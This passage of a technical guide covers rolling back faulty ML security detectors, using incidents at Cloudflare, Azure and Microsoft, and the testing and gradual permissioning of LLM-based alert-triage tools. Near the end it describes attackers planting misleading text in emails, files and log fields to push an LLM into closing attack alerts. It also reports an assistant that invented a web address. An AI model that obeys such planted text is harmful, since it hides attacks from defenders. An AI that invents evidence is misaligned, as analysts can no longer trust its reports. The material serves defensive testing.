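- Train a second challenger without the newest batch of data, and inspect the items on which the two disagree.
- Store each batch separately with its date and source, so that the team can remove a bad one and train again.

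The comparison with a second challenger is the most useful of these for a small team. If one month's user reports make the model much more lenient towards a single sender, file type or region, the two models will disagree mostly there. Analysts can check a sample of the disagreements in an hour or two, before the challenger moves to the next stage.

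## Rolling back a model and undoing its decisions

A rollback replaces a faulty release with the last known good bundle, the most recent one that the team has confirmed to work in production. This stops new wrong decisions but does not correct the ones the tool has already made. The team still has to release items that the tool wrongly held and look for attacks that it let through.

### Three hours at Cloudflare

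The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began when duplicate rows from a database query pushed the bot model's feature file past its limit of 200 features. Cloudflare published a timeline in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' sites begin to return errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
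| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the fault, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Teams concentrate on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the automatic files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and the main impact ends |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Detection took three minutes. Finding the cause took most of the next 126 minutes, and once the teams had decided on the restoration, it took 53 minutes.

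The fault was hard to recognise because it came and went. Engineers were upgrading the database cluster in stages, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an upgraded part. The network could therefore receive either a good or a bad file every five minutes, so it recovered and failed again several times. Once the upgrade reached the whole cluster, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

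Staff first suspected a very large attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, and that made an attack look more likely. The first visible symptom, errors from an internal storage service called Workers KV, also misled engineers, who spent time redirecting its traffic and limiting accounts. If each error message had included the feature file's version, they could have sorted the errors by version and would probably have found the pattern much sooner.

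Sites on the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software showed no errors, but the software gave all their traffic a bot score of zero. A monitor that counts only error pages would have missed this, so a bot detector also needs an alarm on the share of requests without a valid score.

Recovery caused a further problem when customers who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel all tried at once. The backlog made the panel slow or unavailable from 14:40 to 15:30. Teams should expect such a surge and add capacity before they restore a busy service.

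### Triggers and authority

During an incident, people tend to look for one more piece of evidence before they act. Rollback triggers written in advance remove the option to wait. After its outages, Cloudflare decided to apply its rules for software releases to configuration changes as well. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team has to define in advance which measurements show success or failure, how the rollout proceeds and what happens if it fails. If a step fails, the rollback starts automatically.

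These triggers would suit a company that runs a blocking detector on its own computers:

| Trigger | Example limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The tool blocks a critical item | Any | The release system, automatically |
| Items come back without a valid score | Over 1% for five minutes | The release system, automatically |
| Updated machines stop reporting | 2% more than among machines without the update | The release system, automatically |
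| Users or analysts report wrong blocks | Five times the usual hourly number | The on-call engineer |
| The tool misses replayed attacks that the previous bundle caught | Any attack now in circulation | The owner of the service |
| Nobody has found the cause of a serious fault | 30 minutes after the alarm, if any part of the bundle changed in the past day | The on-call engineer |

The release system can roll back a model automatically when the fault is one that an outsider can't easily fake. Attackers can falsely report that a model is blocking legitimate activity, so a rule that triggered rollbacks from those reports would let them remove a new model that was stopping them. An automatic rollback should run only once. If the problem continues, going back another version probably won't help, and a person should take over.

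The 30-minute trigger is the most useful one in the table for a case like Cloudflare's. Counted from the first automated detection, it would have started the rollback at about 12:01. Even if the rollback had again taken 53 minutes, the main impact would have ended at about 12:54 instead of 14:30. The rule will sometimes undo a harmless release, but a team can reinstall that release the next day.

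The on-call engineer should be able to roll back to the last known good bundle without approval, even though a new release needs sign-off. Otherwise, a rollback at night may have to wait until a manager is awake. To keep this safe if the engineer's account is stolen, the permission should cover only bundles that have already passed sign-off, and every rollback should immediately notify the rest of the team.

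Engineers who are authorised to roll back a model must also be able to log in to the tool that does it. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, and in both of its late-2025 outages these controls kept staff out of tools they needed. Only a handful of people could use the emergency route around them. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had since built backup access to 18 key services. A smaller organisation should check whether its rollback tool depends on the detector being rolled back, for example because an engineer has to pass the bot filter to log in.

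### The rollback, step by step

1. Stop automatic updates, scheduled retraining and any program that adjusts thresholds. In Cloudflare's case, the next database query could have overwritten a restored file within five minutes.
2. Copy the faulty bundle, its logs and a sample of the items that it judged wrongly.
3. Score that sample with the last known good bundle. If the old bundle makes the same mistakes, restoring it will not help. The cause is probably a change in the traffic, or a rule that the bundle does not include.
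4. If wrong blocks are doing serious harm in the meantime, switch the tool from blocking to alerting.
5. Restore the whole last known good bundle on a few machines, check it, and then restore it everywhere.
6. Confirm that the fault has gone.
7. Repair past decisions, and keep automatic updates off until someone has fixed the cause.

When a crash is stopping all work, the engineer can skip the third step and go straight to the restoration. The small trial in the fifth step is still worth doing, because it can be very short. Cloudflare finished testing the old file at 14:24 and had a correct one running worldwide six minutes later.

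Restoring only the model often causes a second fault, because the old model needs its own feature code and threshold. Any file the tool downloads at runtime also has to go back to a matching version. The drift monitors need their old reference data too, or they will report the rollback as drift.

A stored bundle should be called "last known good" only if it has run long enough for slow faults to appear. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that carries web traffic for other organisations, had a global outage in October 2025 after an incompatible configuration spread through it. The blogger mohitmishra786 writes in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure* that the configuration passed its health checks and crashed servers only later, during background clean-up. Engineers reportedly had to edit the saved last known good version by hand, and the servers then took about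 four hours to reload their data. This is one person's reconstruction, but any system that saves a new "good" version as soon as it passes a quick check risks saving a faulty one.

A cautious team therefore marks a bundle as last known good only after it has run at full scale for a fixed period, such as two weeks, and also keeps the previous two. For a file that changes every five minutes, the team could keep hourly copies for a day and daily copies for a month.

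Microsoft has since set a target of about ten minutes for Azure Front Door to return automatically to its last known good configuration. It also blocked configuration changes for about a week after the outage while it added safeguards. One of these is a process called the Food Taster, which runs on every server and loads each change before the live software does. If the change crashes the Food Taster, customers notice nothing. This would catch a file like Cloudflare's, though perhaps not a fault that takes an hour to appear.

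**Confirming recovery.** After the rollback, the fixed test items should return their recorded scores, the restored bundle should pass the items that the faulty one wrongly blocked, and the replayed attacks should still raise alerts. The rate of wrong blocks should also return to normal. How long to wait depends on how often the fault caused wrong blocks. If it caused 50 an hour, one hour without any is convincing. If it caused three an hour, an hour without any would happen by chance about 5% of the time even with the fault still present, so the team should wait at least two hours.

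Some users may still see a faulty model's errors after the team has rolled it back, because security tools often store verdicts to save time. A stored "malicious" verdict can remain in use after the model that produced it has been replaced. The team should clear these stored verdicts as part of the rollback.

### Repairing past decisions at Microsoft

Microsoft's email filters have made wrong decisions on a large scale several times. The incidents differ in which part failed, and therefore in what a rollback could do:

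| Incident | Duration | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with Adobe links, April 2025 | 50 hours | Learned model | Replay of the affected links |
| Emails from Gmail accounts, April 2025 | About six days | Learned model | Return to the previous model |
| Emails with ordinary links, February 2026 | Seven and a half days | Rule for web addresses | Unblocking the links and releasing the held messages |
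| Google search links, September 2026 | About seven and a half hours | Classification of links | Correction of the classification |

The Gmail incident is a clear example of a model rollback. From 25 April 2025, a learned model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, sent legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder because they resembled messages in spam attacks. By 1 May, Microsoft had restored the previous working model, and it announced the fix only after a period of monitoring, according to DigitPatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Swapping a model should take minutes or hours, so Microsoft probably spent most of the six days noticing the fault and finding its cause.

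In the Adobe case, which ended the day before the Gmail one began, Microsoft started "Replay Time Travel" on the affected links, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. The name suggests that the system reprocesses stored items with corrected verdicts. Microsoft had used a similar repair in August 2024, when its malware filter held back emails that contained images. SC Magazine's *Microsoft resolves erroneous tagging of emails as malware* quotes the company as saying it had unblocked and automatically replayed over 99% of them.

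Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), traces the February 2026 incident to an updated rule meant to find more sophisticated phishing messages. No model was at fault, so going back to an older one would have changed nothing. The rule sent legitimate emails to quarantine, a holding area that recipients often never check. *Microsoft* (2026), a news digest of the company's preliminary incident report, adds that further bugs in Microsoft's signature systems delayed the rollback. A separate fault then affected the release of the held messages. Microsoft disclosed that fault on 10 February and released the last messages on 12 February.

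**Releasing what the tool held.** Suppose a faulty bundle blocks 1,500 files in six hours, when about 100 would be normal, and the restored bundle clears 1,400 of them. Some of those 1,400 may still be malicious, because the restored bundle also misses attacks. If analysts check a random 300 of them and find no attack, probably fewer than 1% of the 1,400 are malicious. That matches the limit from the earlier example, in which a wrong block cost $50 and a missed attack cost $5,000.

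At 80 labels a day, those checks would take almost four days. The team can shorten the wait by immediately releasing files that were in use before the faulty model release and that a second detector clears. It can then sample the rest, starting with the files people have requested. The team may need to explain late deliveries, because an invoice that arrives a week late can look like fraud to the recipient.

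The repair also has to cover everything the wrong verdicts triggered. During the Google-link incident, administrators could see false alerts in Microsoft's monitoring tools, BleepingComputer reported. Analysts should close such alerts as wrong detections and remove the verdicts from the training data, or the next challenger model will learn the same mistake. Other tools may have disabled accounts, cut computers off from the network or lowered senders' reputations because of the same verdicts, and each of those actions has to be reversed separately.

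Rolling back a model cannot undo all the harm its decisions caused. When Microsoft's filter wrongly flagged Adobe links, users submitted them to ANY.RUN, a service that analyses possible malware and makes some results public. They uploaded more than a thousand files with sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made the analyses private, but it could not know who had already seen them. A team that discovers a large false alarm should therefore quickly tell users that the warning is wrong and that they shouldn't upload the item anywhere.

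**Searching what the tool let through.** The team uses the restored bundle to rescore the items the tool let through, then investigates whatever the bundle flags. Suppose the running example's detector, which scores 10 million events a day, lets everything through for three hours. That is 1.25 million events, about 12 of them attacks. At 99% recall and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a rescan raises about 25 alerts, which one analyst can handle in a day. The rescan is possible only if the tool stored the events, or at least their features.

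The search should begin from when the faulty bundle first went live on any machine, which may be long before the alarm. If the bundle ran for three weeks with poor recall, the rescan covers 210 million events and raises about 2,100 false alerts, more than ten days' work for the whole team. Analysts should then start with the most important machines and the highest scores. If a file has already run, they should investigate the machine as well as delete the file, because the intruder may have installed something else.

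Decisions about web traffic are harder to undo, because the operator cannot bring back a visitor who left after an error page. The operator can still rescore the stored requests and look for what bots did in the meantime, such as creating thousands of accounts.

### Failing open, closed or stale

The team also has to decide what the tool does when it cannot produce a score. It can fail open and let the item through, fail closed and block it, or fail stale and keep using the previous version of whatever broke. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice between open and closed as the kind of trade-off between security and reliability that engineers constantly make, sometimes without noticing.

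In the earlier cost example, blocking was cheaper only if an item had more than about a 1% chance of being malicious. Without a score, the best estimate of that chance is the base rate, which in the running example is one event in 100,000. That is far below the threshold, so the first answer is that the tool should fail open. Over three hours, failing open would let through about 12 attacks and cost about $60,000, while failing closed would cost around $60 million.

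The answer changes when the tool can cheaply delay an item instead of blocking it. If holding an email attachment for an hour costs $1, holding attachments is worthwhile if more than about one in 5,000 is malicious. Many organisations probably exceed that rate, so an email filter can reasonably hold attachments during an outage and let plain text through.

A tool should handle an error on a single item differently from a full outage. Attackers sometimes build files that crash a scanner, hoping it will fail open. If the team's records show that 5% of the files that crash the parser are malicious, the tool should hold every file that crashes it, even though it lets everything through when the whole service is down. An attacker who can cause a full outage can also time an intrusion to match it, so malicious items may be more common than usual during an outage. This is a reason for the most sensitive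 systems to fail closed.

Cloudflare's outage included both kinds of failure. Its login service, Access, turned away most people who tried to sign in, and nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it. Failing closed is right for a login service because its purpose is to keep strangers out. The bot detector also blocked traffic, but by accident. *Code Orange* describes two changes that could have prevented this. The software that read the file could have fallen back on safe default values, though the model would have lost its real-time tuning. The traffic software could also have let requests through when the bot module failed.

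Under the second proposal, requests would get a "passable classification" while the module is down. Inventing a good score is risky because nobody can later tell which requests the model scored as good and which it never scored. Explicitly marking them "not scored" is better, but customers then need to know how their own rules treat that mark. A site could let unscored requests read public pages but ask for extra proof at the login page.

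Under the redesign Cloudflare completed in 2026, its bot software first tries to fail stale, which means it keeps using the old feature file if it cannot read a new one. If no old file is available, it fails open and lets traffic through. For its other products, the company reviewed each kind of failure and chose between failing open and failing closed according to whether reduced service was better than none. It also built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system stopped it.

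Failing stale is usually the best default for a learned detector, since a day-old model catches nearly everything that today's model does. However, it protects only against files that the software can detect as broken, and a file of the right size that lists the features in the wrong order may load without any error. Failing stale can also hide a problem, because the tool keeps working and nobody looks at it. An alarm should go off when the file in use is much older than it should be, such as 30 minutes old for a file that changes every five, and someone should decide what to do once it reaches a maximum age.

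Customers may also decide to bypass a security service when it fails. After the November outage, the news site Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations whose staff had improvised, such as who had approved emergency routing changes, whether anyone had set up new services "just for now" and whether there was a plan to undo all this. Such a bypass is a decision to fail open and can easily outlast the outage, so it should have an owner and an expiry time. The team should also search the traffic that passed while it was in place.

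### What a rollback loses, and smaller fixes

The last known good bundle is older than the one it replaces, so it usually catches fewer recent attacks. Most of the lost detections are likely to be in malware families missing from the older training data, as the *Trident* results suggest. Before a rollback, the team should list the attacks that only the newer bundle catches. Analysts can often write signatures for the most dangerous ones within a day.

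A smaller fix may cost less. Suppose a new bundle wrongly blocks 400 files a day, 300 of which belong to one accounting program. Most of the 400 also score just above the threshold. The old bundle would not block any of them, but it would miss ten attacks a day that the new one catches. At the same costs as before, the options compare like this:

| Response | Wrong blocks a day | Extra missed attacks a day | Daily cost |
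|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 400 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Add an exception for the accounting program | 100 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Raise the threshold slightly | 20 | 2 | $11,000 |
| Roll back | 0 | 10 | $50,000 |

The exception is the best choice because the errors have one known, harmless source. If the bundle had blocked 4,000 unrelated files a day, doing nothing would cost $200,000 and the rollback would be cheaper. A rollback is also better when nobody understands the fault, since the known errors may be only part of the damage. A threshold change suits errors that cluster just above the cut-off, but it alters the release bundle, so the team should first check it against the critical items and the replayed attacks.

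An exception should be as narrow as possible. During the Gmail incident, Microsoft noted that administrators could write rules to allow the affected messages. A rule that allowed every message from Gmail would also let in spam from anyone with a free account, so it makes sense to list only known correspondents and remove the rule when the incident ends.

Exceptions do not always work. In February 2026, Exchange Online labelled the held messages as high-confidence phishing, a label that overrides most of a customer's own permissions. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* describes administrators who listed trusted senders without effect. Some organisations sent their mail through other services or phoned partners to check what had arrived. The override helps stop attackers from exploiting careless exceptions, but it left customers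 dependent on the vendor.

Users may have no way around a wrong block. In the September 2026 incident, Microsoft's link protection blocked Google search links in email and Teams, and also in web browsers outside those apps, so copying a link into the browser did not help, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. Before an incident, a buyer can test which kinds of verdict its exceptions can override. For verdicts they can't override, it needs a contact at the vendor and another channel for urgent messages.

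### Drills

An emergency control that nobody has tried may not work. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the bot-detector outage, Cloudflare had another outage while protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The main change went out gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it, so engineers turned that tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule.

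They had used the switch many times and followed the written procedure, but they had never applied it to this type of rule. Doing so triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for years. The switch took effect across the whole network within seconds and affected sites behind about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, as Cloudflare (2025) reported that day. Automated alerts arrived within three minutes of the change, and engineers reversed it and restored all traffic after 25 minutes.

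Drills should cover every kind of item a control can act on. Operators should test a bot filter's off-switch on every rule type and an antivirus rollback on every supported version of Windows. They should run these tests on a few machines first, because the control itself may fail.

Cloudflare's later programme started with small-team exercises, followed on 7 April 2026 by a drill in which more than 200 people took part and engineers practised using the emergency access routes. A team of five can run a useful exercise in an afternoon once a quarter, in which someone who did not write the rollback instructions restores the last known good bundle on a group of test machines while a colleague times it. This often reveals expired certificates, missing library versions or a stored model that no longer loads.

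Drills can add difficulties, such as blocking the engineer's normal login or leaving the automatic update running until someone remembers to stop it. The team should also place 50 harmless messages in quarantine and release them all, since Microsoft's experience in February 2026 shows that bulk release can fail separately from the rollback. Engineers can also give the tool an oversized, empty or corrupted data file on a test machine and check that it keeps using the old file and raises an alarm.

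## Tools built on large language models

A large language model (LLM) is trained on a vast amount of text so that it can continue any text it receives. Security teams use LLMs to sort alerts, read suspicious files and code, and carry out responses such as cutting a computer off from the network. Most teams don't train the models themselves. They write instructions, called a prompt, and send them with each item to a model on the provider's servers. In an agent, the model can also output requests for searches or other actions, and the results become part of its next input.

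### What the bundle contains now

The release bundle holds the prompt, the exact model version, the tools the model can call, the documents the system retrieves for it (such as a list of the company's servers) and the rules that turn its answer into a verdict. Rewording even one sentence of the prompt can change verdicts, so it counts as a release.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an assistant that they built for a university's security operations centre. From April to July 2026, analysts used it on 108 alert tickets. It returned "uncertain" on 40 of them, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from outside the network. The analysts knew that students there often set up such tunnels, but the assistant had no source for that fact. A team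 could add it to the prompt in one sentence. That sentence would also make the assistant more likely to treat an intruder's tunnel as harmless, so it needs the same tests as an exception to a rule.

Analyst feedback can also change the bundle. Microsoft lets analysts explain in plain language why its Security Alert Triage Agent misjudged a reported email. If the analyst chooses, the agent stores the explanation as a lesson and applies it to similar emails. A team should therefore keep a dated list of lessons and rerun its tests after adding a batch of them.

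### Error rates in current tests

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, released the Deception Benchmark in September 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*. It tests whether a model can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. Of its 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, 9,695 count towards the score, and about half of those are vulnerable. In 6,988 of the scored samples, the safe and vulnerable versions differ by a small fix. In the other 2,707, both versions have the same code, and whether an attack would work depends only on the surrounding system, such as a network rule.

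Independent reviewers checked every label without seeing each other's answers. AWS's *The state of AI for security* reports that disputed samples went to an unscored pool instead of being relabeled. People also checked 100 random scored samples and found no label errors. AWS keeps the labels secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

AWS tested 12 models with two prompts, a direct question and one that asks for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw. These are five of the results:

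| Model | Direct: safe code flagged | Direct: flaws missed | Proof: safe code flagged | Proof: flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

AWS considers error rates below 10% on both measures the minimum for production use, and none of the 24 combinations of model and prompt met that standard. False alarms would make up a larger share of alerts in ordinary code, where flaws are rarer. If one function in 20 had a flaw, only about 15% of the alerts from Claude Opus 5 with the proof prompt would be real.

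These figures also overstate the errors on everyday code because AWS removed samples that the models classified easily. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and the table omits the strongest models of late 2026. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised models, reports false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for general models on a different set of functions. Buyers can reasonably conclude that code-review tools need testing on safe code that looks dangerous.

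**Sorting alerts.** Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded company activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts to close or pass to an analyst. Attacks had caused 225 of them. All five common agent designs, running on the older model GPT-4.1, wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest design did best. Having agents review their own answers made results worse, and one design that did this corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

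Empty searches often led to missed attacks. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The researchers then built an agent with three parts. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, the second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and the third, a judge, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This agent missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

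That result is encouraging but probably optimistic, because the researchers designed the agent after studying failures on the same alerts. The alerts were also less varied than those in a real queue. Three detection rules produced 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and two kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the attack alerts. Attacks are also much rarer in a real queue.

Other tests point in different directions:

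| Test | Attacks missed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent for investigating incidents, averaged over ten runs | 2.9% (14 of 475) | 73.4% |
| Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, alert sorting in a simulated company | 31–44% | 90% |
| Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Microsoft's internal measurements on reported emails | About 20% | Not given |

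In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 rejected nearly all false alarms in two small sets of alerts, one of 100 and one of 35. The smaller set contained only five real attacks, so even a model that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of such attacks.

**Errors in live use.** The university deployment is the best recent evidence from real work. The assistant's verdict matched the analyst's on 72 of the 108 tickets and contradicted it outright on seven. In all seven, the assistant reported an attack and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement. The assistant also once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

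Analysts overturned none of the assistant's 38 "harmless" verdicts, but this is weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because the analysts chose which tickets to give it and saw its draft before deciding. In Bono's experiment at Microsoft, 167 outside analysts sorted emails, and some of the analysts could see an agent's verdicts. When the researchers planted a wrong "not malicious" verdict on a phishing email, 46% of the analysts who saw it missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who had no agent. Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no clear difference. Anyone who checks alerts that a tool has closed should therefore judge them without seeing its verdict.

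### Running each test several times

A conventional detector normally gives the same file the same score every time, but an LLM may return different verdicts on the same alert. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two general benchmarks. Outcomes varied noticeably for every model, even though the researchers set temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero where they could. They attribute the variation at zero temperature to details of how servers process requests in batches. Two years of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly.

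If a tool is right 95% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that it gets a case right in all five runs is:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

An attacker can try the same attack repeatedly. If a tool catches each attempt 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is about 23% over five attempts and more than half over 14.

Real errors are rarely spread so evenly, so the team has to measure the figure instead of calculating it. Here are three tools, each of which is right in 95% of runs on 100 test cases:

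| Where the errors are | Cases right in all five runs | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Every case is right 95% of the time | 77 | A majority vote of five runs, which would be right 99.9% of the time |
| 90 cases are always right, and 10 are right half the time | 90 | Sending cases with split votes to an analyst |
| 95 cases are always right, and five are always wrong | 95 | A better prompt, better data or another model |

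A gate should therefore report three figures, separately for attacks and harmless items: the average share classified correctly per run, the share classified correctly in every run, and the share misclassified in every run. Majority voting doesn't correct errors that repeat across most runs. Tsegai and colleagues tried a majority vote of three runs, and it still missed 54.2% of attack alerts.

A stricter rule closes an alert only if all five runs call it harmless. Suppose each run catches an attack 70% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless alert 10% of the time. If the runs were independent, the tool would wrongly close 0.2% of attacks, but it would also close only 59% of harmless alerts. It would cost five times as much as a single run, and if the runs tended to miss the same attacks, it would wrongly close more of them.

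Five runs per case are enough for a general test but may not expose a rare error. If a tool gets a case wrong in one run out of ten, five runs have a 41% chance of revealing the error, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Even 300 runs without an error show only that the error rate on that case is probably below 1%. For files that the tool must never block, a fixed list in ordinary code is safer than relying on any number of test runs.

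Most teams can afford to run each case several times. The simplest design in the study by Tsegai and colleagues used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per alert, so running 1,000 cases five times each takes about 25 million. The most elaborate design used more than six times as many.

### Refusals, odd outputs and text aimed at the model

An LLM may refuse to answer, return a verdict in the wrong format or call a tool that does not exist. The gate must count each of these as a failure. Leaving them out overstates the tool's performance, because refusals tend to happen on attacks. In *Trident*, researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the recorded behaviour of 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs. The provider blocked three requests as prohibited content, all of them concerning malware. Recall was 96.2% with those three counted as misses and would have been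 96.8% without them.

If the model refuses or gives a malformed answer in production, the tool should send the alert to an analyst and never close it. The team should also track the refusal rate, since a sudden rise may mean the provider has changed its filters.

Attackers write the emails, the file contents and some of the log fields that a tool analyses, so they can include text meant to influence the model. Canale found that false innocent explanations in such fields made the model close more attack alerts, even though its prompt told it to distrust the material. Such instructions therefore help only partly, and limits on what the tool can do are more dependable because they hold whatever the model returns. The gate should include items with misleading text added, which testers prepare in isolation, and count any change of verdict towards "harmless" as a failure.

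### Do language models hold up better against drift?

An LLM has general knowledge about software that a detector trained on one month's files lacks. *Trident* gives an example from earlier research: in one malware dataset, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malicious files. An ordinary model could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, whereas an LLM would recognize it from its training data as the name of a music service.

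The study, from May 2026, tested this on programs from 2019 and 2020, using the LLM-written rules described earlier, which the LLM based on sandbox records of malware. The complete system, Trident, then takes a vote among a decision tree that uses the file's contents, the rules, and the LLM's own verdict. It calls the LLM only when the tree and the rules disagree. Average results over the following months were:

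| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision tree, retrained monthly with new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules, with the LLM for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

After a year, Trident's F1 score was still 0.975, while the score of the tree alone had declined. Much of the benefit comes from the behaviour records, because malware authors can easily change how a file looks but have more difficulty finding a new way to survive a restart or hide files. The LLM on its own flagged 8.8% of harmless programs, which is too many for a stand-alone detector.

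Most of the malware that the rules missed had crashed or detected the sandbox, leaving an almost empty record. Running a program can also take five minutes or more. The LLM's training data may have included these old files, so the researchers wrote new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. Recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% for the earlier rules on the old data, so memorisation probably does not explain the result. The researchers had no new harmless programs, so the false-positive rate on current software is unknown.

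Rules written by a large language model are ordinary text, which helps with releases. A team can test them on harmless files, give them a version number and keep using them after the provider withdraws the model.

### When the provider changes the model

*Trident* had to finish one of its checks with Gemini version 3.1 because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro partway through. Any team that uses a model hosted by another company faces the same risk.

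A provider usually offers a model under a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and under an undated alias or a name ending in "-latest", which can point to a newer version later. Pinning means calling the dated name. An alias is more dangerous for a security tool because its verdicts can change while it keeps working, whereas a pinned version fails visibly when the provider retires it. Sometimes, though, the documentation lists only an alias. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced models for approved defenders under names such as "daybreak-blue-latest".

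In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but warns that cloud platforms may have other dates. OpenAI's notice varies, and its *Deprecations* page lists 60 days for one coding model in November 2025 and 91 days for a chat model. Vendors can also shut down products built around models. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

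OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asks whether it is safe to migrate from the dated version of GPT-5 mini to its undated alias. For a security tool, this is safe only if the team repeats its tests whenever the alias points to a different version.

The AWS results show why a newer model needs a full test. With the same proof prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 10.1% of safe code and GPT-5.5 flagged 63.6%. A team that had tuned its process for GPT-5.4 would have had about six times as many false alarms after upgrading, but would have missed fewer real flaws.

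A 60-day notice leaves enough time if the team starts at once:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Run the full test on the replacement with the old prompt, five times per case |
| 6–20 | Adjust the prompt and limits, using separate cases |
| 21–25 | Run the full test again on cases that nobody used for the adjustments |
| 26–39 | Shadow run |
| 40–52 | Canary and wider rings |
| 53–60 | Spare time |

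The team cannot roll back to a model that the provider has retired. It needs a tested substitute, such as a second provider's model or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. The university's assistant ran on open-weight models inside the organisation, which also kept its data there. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored an F1 of 0.952 in their redesigned agent, compared with 0.958 for GPT-4.1. Without a tested substitute, the fallback is to return all alerts to analysts.

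The provider may still change its filters or servers after a team pins the model version. A daily check for such changes can use 50 stored cases that the tool got right in 30 out of 30 runs. If the tool's true error rate on these cases is 1%, an alarm set to go off at three or more wrong answers will go off by chance about one day in 70.

### Widening permission to act

A tool that only drafts reports can waste time, but a tool that closes alerts can hide an attack. It makes sense to grant permissions one step at a time:

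| Step | What the tool may do | Evidence needed to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search records and draft a report | The repeated test and a shadow run |
| 2 | Reorder the queue | Real attacks move up, including the ones that the tool handles worst |
| 3 | Close alerts of named types | A miss rate below a limit based on cost, and blind checks of closed alerts |
| 4 | Propose an action, such as isolating a computer, for a person to approve | Few rejected proposals, and a tested way to undo each action |
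| 5 | Take reversible actions alone, up to an hourly limit | A long record at step 4 with no serious error |

The university's assistant stayed at the first step. All its tools were read-only, so a faulty run could only waste an investigation. Its builders used it themselves before giving it to experienced analysts. Microsoft's agent works at the third step because it closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the others open. Administrators switch it on separately for each group of alerts, and Microsoft recommends giving it its own identity and only the permissions it needs.

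Letting a tool close alerts requires much stronger evidence than letting it draft reports. The running example's detector raises 199 alerts a day, of which 99 are real. A tool that closed 90 of the 100 false ones would save a little over two analyst-days, or about $1,350 at $600 per analyst-day. If a missed attack costs $5,000, that saving covers only about one missed attack every four days, a miss rate of 0.27%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 1,100 attack alerts with no misses. At 3.1%, the miss rate of the best agent in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, the tool would miss about three attack alerts a day, at a cost of $15,000. This team should let the tool reorder the queue but leave closing alerts to people.

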